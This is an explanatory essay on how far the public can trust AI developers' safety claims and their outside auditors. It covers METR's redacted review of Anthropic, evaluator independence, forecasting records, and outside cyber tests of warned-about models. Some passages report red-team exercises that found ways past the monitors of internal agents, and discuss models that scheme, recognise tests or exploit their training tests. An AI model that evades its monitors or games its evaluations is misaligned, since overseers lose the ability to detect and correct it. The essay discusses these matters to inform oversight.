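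### What METR saw and could not publish

The public can check only part of METR's case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

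Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material included estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were improving, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might speed up its competitors. That reason is plausible, but readers can't tell whether a particular redaction was necessary.

Earlier in 2026, METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a pilot study of the risk that AI agents might operate outside a company's control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of the companies redacted information important to its conclusions. Readers could therefore see most of what mattered to METR in that study, but not in the November one.

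Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence supports its case more strongly than the published evidence does. It may, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. The redacted pages therefore might not settle the matter.

A reader who accepts the estimate of about 2 is in the position Hardwig described. The published benchmark scores give them some evidence about Anthropic's progress, but they must otherwise trust that METR has good reasons for its estimate. METR's expertise and its surprise at the result are both evidence that it does. Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish an alarming conclusion is weaker evidence, because Amodei had already argued in September that AI was speeding up AI development and that the industry should slow down.

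METR's work on acceleration came close to AAL-2. Its staff saw a lot of non-public data and could compare Anthropic's statements with internal figures. But AAL-2 also requires a broad look at the company's risks, and this assessment was narrower. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR saw only what Anthropic allowed, so it could not have ruled out deception, which an AAL-4 audit would do.

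### Attacking the safeguards

METR has also sent people into companies to attack their safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned behaviour by its agents, and they also found several new vulnerabilities.

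These exercises took far less time than the assessment of Anthropic's research and produced definite results that a company could act on. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. The patches could leave other weaknesses in place.

The findings matter to the argument that risk is low because Anthropic's case for its safeguards relies on monitors catching a misbehaving model. If one person can find several ways past a monitoring system in three weeks, a capable model might find some too. A reviewer who had only read a description of the system could have asked whether such gaps existed, but would have had to trust the company's answer.

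Even with more access, auditors need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before the science is ready for them. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A developer can report good scores on alignment tests, but even an auditor with every file in the company would find it hard to tell whether training has made the model safer or just better at those tests.

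### The company that publishes most

Anthropic has received most of the criticism described here, largely because it has given outsiders the most to examine. METR's publications list includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and none of a similar report by another company. METR could find the miscounted survey answer only because Anthropic had based an argument on a survey and asked METR to review it. The Next Web learned from Anthropic's own report about the gap in the biological-weapons filters, which it called more serious than the change in the misalignment rating that most reporters had focused on.

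Counting criticisms is therefore a poor way to compare companies. Suppose two companies each have 20 flaws in their safety work. Outsiders can find ten at the company that publishes detailed reports, but only one at the company that publishes almost nothing. The more open company would attract ten times as much criticism despite being no worse. If readers then trusted it less, other companies would learn to publish less.

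The criticisms can still be correct and serious, since a company's openness doesn't fix a weak survey or a filter that isn't running. But readers can take into account how much each company has exposed to criticism. Mowshowitz did this when he read the August Risk Report. He had already expected mistakes at least as bad as those it disclosed, so they didn't lower his opinion of the company, provided it hadn't left out the worst ones.

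## Who pays, chooses and limits the checkers

A reader who can't check Anthropic's claims can turn to METR, but then has to decide whether to believe METR. Another auditor could review METR's work, but someone would then have to vouch for that auditor. Philosophers call this a regress, and adding auditors never ends it.

A regress of checkers ends if it reaches a fact readers can check for themselves, as Valsorda did with Claude's answer about the NSA's seeds. Few claims about AI risk allow this. The alternative is to make sure an auditor gains little from a false report and risks losing a lot. Readers can then, in Baier's terms, rely on the auditor's interests without having to trust in the auditor's good will, but they need to know who chooses the auditor, who pays and who could expose a mistake.

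### The factories of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on such arrangements concerns factory pollution. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

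Under the old system, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Despite these rules, auditors were probably skipping some measurements, because plants typically paid less than a full set would have cost. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300.

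All 473 plants that needed these audits in two industrial regions took part. A random half of them came under a new system with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the organisers had picked at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
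- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, and many of these were just below it. False reports were more common for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. Duflo and colleagues found that 59% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while auditors reported only 7%. So of every 100 plants, 93 got a clean report, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. A clean report should have raised a reader's belief that a plant complied from 41% to at most 44%.

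The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties, polluted less.

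Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although they have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

The repeat readings show that a small amount of checking can support a lot of trust. If an auditor invented readings at ten plants, and each plant had an independent 20% chance of a repeat reading, the agency would have an 89% chance of checking at least one of them. The agency could also have lied, but the plants did not choose or pay it.

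### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that chooses its own evaluator can benefit from leniency even if every evaluator reports honestly. Suppose strict evaluators catch 80% of dangerous models and lenient ones catch 30%. As before, a pass from a strict evaluator would lower a 10% chance of danger to about 2%, but a pass from a lenient one would lower it only to about 7%. If the developer chose the evaluator, a cautious reader should assume 7%. If someone else had drawn the evaluator at random from equal numbers of both kinds, the figure would be about 5%.

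Random assignment needs enough qualified auditors, though. Gujarat had many audit firms, but few organisations can assess a leading AI model. Central funding is easier to copy, because developers could pay into a fund that someone else controls.

Repeat checks are harder to copy for AI. A second team can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but Cotra points out that researchers have no settled measure of whether an AI system might undermine human control. One team could honestly estimate that Anthropic was improving its models 1.5 times as fast as before, and another 2.5 times, since METR's own range runs from 1.3 to 3. A fund that paid evaluators for agreeing with each other might only teach them to give the same answer.

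Repeat checks would work for narrower claims. A second team could count the blank answers in a staff survey, or send trial requests to see whether a biological-weapons filter is running. Anthropic got both of these wrong in February. Repeating a test of the model itself can require more access. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said it may require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Developers of closed models keep these secret.

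Gujarat also had a regulator that received the reports and could punish plants. The researchers think the plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to get more reliable information. METR publishes its findings for readers who mostly can't impose a penalty.

### The terms of METR's access

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October 2026. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories defined in advance, such as commercial secrets, but Anthropic also decides what falls into those categories.

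| | Old system in Gujarat | New system in Gujarat | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random draw | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The plant | Central pool | METR's donors, with free use of models from Anthropic |
| Who repeats the work | Almost nobody | Independent agency | No announced outside body |
| Who can withhold findings | Nobody officially | Nobody officially | Anthropic, within set categories |

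METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed something and to say whether a finding depended on it. This partly solves the problem Dye described, in which people with bad news can pass for people with no news. When METR writes that Anthropic removed most of its best evidence, readers know the evidence exists but still can't tell how strong it is.

Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, doubts that this rule will hold. She told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that she expects politics and commercial interests, not technical considerations, to decide what gets removed. An unfavourable fact can also be a real trade secret. For example, an estimate of how quickly a company's algorithms are improving could help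 competitors and alarm the public.

An outsider who has seen the full text can at least judge whether the redactions were reasonable. METR did this in its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, rating Anthropic's redactions on four criteria. A British parliamentary committee tried to examine the redactions in the November assessment. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for them.

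Anthropic refused to supply the missing information. Its head for the UK and Ireland replied in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

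After the refusal, the committee still has to trust the checkers. It can read METR's conclusion and Anthropic's agreement with it, but not the evidence behind them. A legislature could name a small group of people, bound to secrecy, to read the full version and report whether it supports the published one. A few more people would learn the secrets, but everyone else could rely on readers Anthropic had not chosen.

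### Money and access

METR looks more financially independent than the old Gujarat auditors were. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its donors include large foundations, private individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could survive without Anthropic's favour.

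In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before the October announcement, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too easy to remove. METR also accepts free tokens, the units of model use that AI companies sell, which Gyges thinks could be worth millions of dollars. METR needs to run the models to test them, but it could buy the tokens or have a fund buy them.

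Gyges also traced money through several organisations. The charitable funder Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, supported the research centre that METR split off from. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. By Gyges' account, METR appears to have mostly cut its tie to Coefficient, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR from the start but admits having no proof.

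Other evaluators set different limits on funding. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows donations from developers' employees and discloses them. In 2025, Anthropic employees gave 32% of Transluce's revenue from their personal holdings, and OpenAI employees gave 6%. None of the revenue came from the companies themselves, and the donations came without conditions. But an evaluator that gets almost a third of its income from one company's staff still has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Transluce publishes the figure, so readers can take it into account.

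In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped funding and staffing links across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wants to set standards for AI evaluation. He found billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspected oil companies. His map does not show whether these links changed any findings.

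Even an evaluator with no financial conflict of interest would depend on the developer for access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR wrote in its November report that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Gyges writes that METR's staff know Anthropic can throw them out. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to that of examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR itself once played down such comparisons. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR described its first work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and denied having audited either.

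METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it has become too lenient. It criticised Anthropic's staff survey, wrote that the company may have crossed its own warning threshold, and disclosed the redactions even though it could lose access for doing so. But readers cannot tell whether it toned down or left out other criticisms.

### Friends, colleagues and job offers

Close relationships can affect a checker's judgement even when no money is involved. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

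Auditors who work inside the company could form even stronger ties of this kind. Edwards called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and end up among friends, which makes criticism difficult.

But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, because even a million files are useless if nobody explains them. METR's assessment relied partly on interviews with Anthropic's staff. Auditors learn the most from the same conversations that create friendships, so auditors kept at a distance would learn less.

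Companies could rotate auditors, but Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors did not keep audits honest under the old system. Having a colleague who stays outside the company review the auditor's work may help more. METR did something similar when a member of its November team received a job offer from Anthropic. The member declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

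*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses this case to criticise AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. The AEF-1 checklist covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It doesn't cover people who have just left the developer or are discussing a job there, so METR could correctly answer "No". METR disclosed the offer anyway, but an evaluator that only followed the checklist could have kept quiet.

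Another of Bak-Coleman's examples involves a bias against the developer being assessed. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would work inside the company as an assessor, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns a stake, Goodfire has a shareholder that might profit from bad news about OpenAI. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose the stake but could still assess OpenAI. American heart associations are stricter with the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a competitor may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

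Some of these gaps would be easy to close. The scientific journal *PNAS* expects authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months, and evaluators could do the same. Banning everyone with such a history would have much greater drawbacks. ChatGPT had only just appeared four years before December 2026, so a four-year ban would rule out almost anyone who had helped to build a leading chatbot. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and many of the people who could fill those roles have worked for a developer.

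The number of auditors matters too. METR has told journalists that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people can't follow everything such a company does, even if they are entirely independent. They can sample its work, as Gujarat's agency did, provided they choose the sample.

### Whether the checks come too late

Developers also limit when evaluators can examine a model. METR usually receives a model shortly before release, when training is over. Apollo Research, which studies scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals), argues that testing finished models is too late and wants outsiders to assess the training itself.

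A finished model that schemes might recognise a test and behave well, so passing would be weak evidence that it is safe. Records from training might show when the model began to exploit its tests, or whether a new kind of reward preceded a change in its behaviour. Finding such problems early would also be cheaper for the developer, which could change the training before it had a product to launch.

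Apollo Research accepts that developers know far more about their own training than an outsider could feasibly learn. But it argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that one outside team could use those skills at several companies. Apollo would itself be a natural candidate for the work it recommends. The outside team could examine sensitive material and report only its conclusion. This would work only if many developers took part, and it would leave the public even more dependent on the assessor's word, since training methods are among a company's most valuable secrets.

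### When a false claim has a price

An auditor's report has more force if a false safety claim can cost the developer money. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

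The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose, as before, that a developer announces that 60 of 100 unsafe models are safe, having missed the problem in 35 of them and hidden it in the other 25. If the law deterred every lie, the 35 mistakes would remain, and only better tests could remove them. A reader who was 90% confident that a model was safe would then become about 96% confident after the developer announced that it was, instead of 94%.

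A law without the exception might push developers toward vague claims that nobody could prove false. The requirement that the statement be reasonable also helps, because a developer would find it harder to defend a claim that its filter was running if it had never checked. But the fine is small for companies of this size. If the state had a 10% chance of proving a lie, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. Lost customers and lawsuits are probably a stronger deterrent.

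SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents it requires them to publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years. Developers therefore can't rule out that someone will compare the two versions.

The European Union relies more on outside testing. Under its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. The developer still picks the evaluator, and may skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving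 regulators misleading information in response to a request.

Lawsuits can also make safety claims about everyday use expensive for developers. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. No court has yet tested the allegations, so the suits are weak evidence about whether OpenAI's safety claims were false. But if the cases proceed, the states can ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over internal records, which no invited evaluator can do.

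### Auditors by the end of December

The US government has also asked for auditors, but only through voluntary commitments. In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a commitment to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before some of the audit standards are settled.

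People disagree about who should qualify as an evaluator. Anthropic has named the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio as evaluators alongside METR, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Large consultancies have the staff that METR lacks and long experience of checking whether a company follows its own procedures. Specialist groups know more about how models misbehave, but some have been attacked for their ties to the effective altruism movement, as Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. Compliance firms such as Schellman sell audits, so they would gain business from a rule that favoured professional auditors.

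A developer can pass a procedural audit and still do badly in a risk assessment. An accountant could confirm that the developer ran every test its policy required, while a specialist might find those tests too weak to detect the danger. A developer that hired only the accountant could truthfully say it had passed an independent audit.

Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. One design, suggested by Gujarat's example, is for the government to collect a fee from each developer, pay auditors from a common fund and assign them to developers. Developers would then lose the power to reward a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. Researchers would not have to agree on how to measure AI risk before governments adopted this design.

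## When disbelief is the mistake

A reader who has seen how much control developers keep over their auditors may decide to disbelieve everything developers say, but this leads to errors too. Suppose companies make 100 bold announcements about AI in a year and 30 are true. Someone who dismisses them all is right about 70 and wrong about 30. If 60 of the next year's 100 are true, dismissing them all would be wrong 60 times, and a reader who has stopped looking at the evidence won't notice the change.

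### What forecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields. Others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results that AI went on to achieve:

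| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But a general improvement in language models would make all four more likely, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four separate ones.

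They were too optimistic about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. So it would also be wrong to conclude that forecasters always underestimate new technology.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a formula that extended existing trends. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views about long-term dangers. The forecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks is therefore little evidence that the participants most worried about human extinction were right.

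People can learn from such mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks. Machine-learning researchers had improved their forecasts by the second year, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

AI progress has outpaced more recent forecasts too. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts for the institute, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 4% a year. An AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, appeared a year later.

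Even professional evaluators have underestimated how quickly AI is improving. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of nearly threefold. Newer models then exceeded the earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

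Forecasters have since raised their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers the same people gave in mid-2025 and about nine months later. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly where the experts had started.

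Dismissing the boldest predictions has often been right, though. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by September. Four had failed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one that came true was an Olympiad gold medal, the result superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a small and unusual sample, and some of the failures were mostly wrong about timing. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code missed its 2025 deadline, but by August 2026 Claude was writing a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products.

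A dismissal can also be correct when someone makes it and wrong a year later. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, maintained that this was true in 2025 but wrote that AI forecasters had since come close to human performance. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but tournament results support it. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten best AI forecasters trailed a team of ten professionals by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 points in summer 2026. The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance.

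### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Bloom lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, although somebody may have published one.

In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had helped with ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

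Readers who believed Weil's claim misunderstood what GPT-5 had done. It had searched the literature well, which was useful, but had not produced ten new proofs. Readers could have avoided this mistake by checking what "open" meant on Bloom's website or by waiting for Bloom to respond.

Other readers drew much broader conclusions from the embarrassment. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) took it as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". The blunder was good evidence that OpenAI's executives didn't check their posts carefully, but weak evidence about what the next models could do, because an executive could misdescribe a literature search whether or not AI was about to start solving open problems.

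Suppose a reader thought there was a 50% chance that AI would solve important open problems within a year. Suppose also that a blunder like Weil's had a 10% chance of happening if AI was that close and a 15% chance if it was not. The blunder should then have lowered the reader's estimate only to 40%.

Over the following months, AI tools helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, by a count started by the mathematician Terence Tao. Most of this help was still literature search, but in many cases the models combined known theorems into a solution. In May 2026, seven months after Weil's post, OpenAI announced the disproof of a belief mathematicians had held for nearly 80 years. In October it released the 722 manuscripts. Anyone who had concluded from Weil's mistake that AI could only find other people's proofs was now badly wrong.

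OpenAI announced a success both times, so readers needed evidence other than its word to tell which one was real. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) notes that the company published supporting remarks from several mathematicians, including Bloom, with the May result. Bloom had rejected the first claim, so his support for the second was much better evidence than OpenAI's own announcement.

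### When a developer warns of danger

Some people dismiss a developer's warnings about its own model as marketing. Such warnings seem to go against the developer's interests, but a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how powerful the model is.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave about 40 selected companies access to the model to use for defence. In *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable 'Weapons We Can't Even Envision'*, Small (2026) reported that critics considered the warning a marketing ploy. In *Anthropic's Mythos*, Trent asked whether the warning was carefully crafted hype.

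The marketing argument can be tested with Bayes' rule. Suppose a reader thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and its developer issues public warnings for 40% of its dangerous models and 2% of its safe ones. Of 1,000 such models, the developer would warn about 40 of the 100 dangerous ones and 18 of the 900 safe ones. A warning therefore raises the chance of danger from 10% to 40 out of 58, or about 69%.

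Now suppose the developer likes the publicity and warns about 20% of its safe models. It then issues 180 false warnings along with the 40 true ones, so the chance that a model it warns about is dangerous is only 18%.

| Share of safe models the developer warns about | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|
| 2% | 69% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 40% | 10% |

Marketing can therefore make a large difference, but even at 20%, a warning nearly doubles the original 10%. A reader who ignores warnings assumes that the developer warns about safe models as often as about dangerous ones, as in the last row of the table.

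The developer's motive is a reason to suspect that the false-warning rate is above 2%, but it doesn't show how far above, so it can't settle which row is right. The developer's record is more useful. If a developer had released 20 safe models without ever announcing that a model was too dangerous to release, a false-warning rate of 20% would be hard to believe. The chance of such a record would be only about 1% at that rate, compared with 67% at a rate of 2%.

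Developers had rarely withheld a model on these grounds. Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos* says the decision set Mythos apart from every other major release in recent years, and names OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 as the last comparable case. Milder warnings about AI are much more common, so readers can learn less from them.

Incentives can also change, which makes an old record less reliable. A company preparing to sell shares has more to gain from looking powerful. Anthropic confidentially filed to go public about two months after the announcement, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, just over a week later.

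A warning is also more credible when issuing it costs the company money. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model, so its warning was harder to fake than a paragraph about danger in a product launch. The loss was limited, though, because selected companies still got access and the announcement attracted a lot of attention.

### Outside tests of the warnings

Once outsiders test a model, the developer's motives matter much less. Suppose a test finds a dangerous ability in 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. If it finds the ability in this model, a reader who had put the chance of danger at 69% should raise it to about 98%, and one who had discounted the developer's warning and put it at 18% should raise it to 80%. Both should now think the model is probably dangerous, even if they still disagree about the company.

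AISI tested Mythos Preview soon after Anthropic's announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It completed the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts.

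These results supported part of the warning. But the network was small and weakly defended, nobody was trying to stop the intruder, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The tests also did not confirm the claim, reported by Small, that the model could exploit power grids and hospitals. The model failed an exercise involving industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the failure showed little about what it could do to the equipment.

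OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks such abilities increasingly emerge as models get better at programming and working independently. GPT-5.5's result made Anthropic's warning more credible, but it also meant that withholding Mythos could not keep similar abilities out of other companies' products.

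The release of Fable 5 in June was harder to interpret. It could mean that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, or that it now had safeguards good enough for a public release. A reader couldn't tell which without knowing how well those safeguards worked.

The warning about GPT-2 looks weaker. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full model, partly out of concern that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the model in full nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Digital Citizen notes that many people at the time criticised the decision to withhold it as overcautious. Crawford, a blogger, saw the same mixture of safety concerns and hype in the announcement of Mythos.

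GPT-2 was much less capable than the models that later made fluent machine-written text cheap and common, so the warning may have correctly anticipated those models even if it was wrong about GPT-2. The delay may also have prevented some misuse. A warning that leads people to take precautions can be hard to confirm afterwards, and readers who count every unconfirmed warning as false will overestimate how often warnings are false. Still, nothing that happened after the full release showed that GPT-2 had been too dangerous to publish, so the GPT-2 case is closer to a false alarm than the Mythos case is.

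Later, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI issued a more precise warning that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the model's hacking abilities under its safety framework. A model gets this rating if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

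Early outside evidence was mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of Irregular's "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenge.

The next test produced a much clearer result. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

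| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out much longer. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

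AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. The network had no active defenders, who might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The 23 successes show that the models can reliably break into this one network, but are much weaker evidence of how they would do on others.

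Even so, anyone who dismissed OpenAI's rating as marketing would have underestimated what the models could do. But the result did not mean that any customer could now break into any company.

### What each mistake costs

People often have to act before outside tests settle the matter. Suppose a hospital hears a warning about a new model and must decide whether to take emergency precautions. If F is the cost of acting on a false alarm and M is the extra loss from ignoring a real danger, the hospital should act when

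chance of danger > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a false alarm costs $100,000 and a missed danger costs $900,000, the threshold falls to 10%. If the missed danger costs $9.9 million instead, it falls to 1%.

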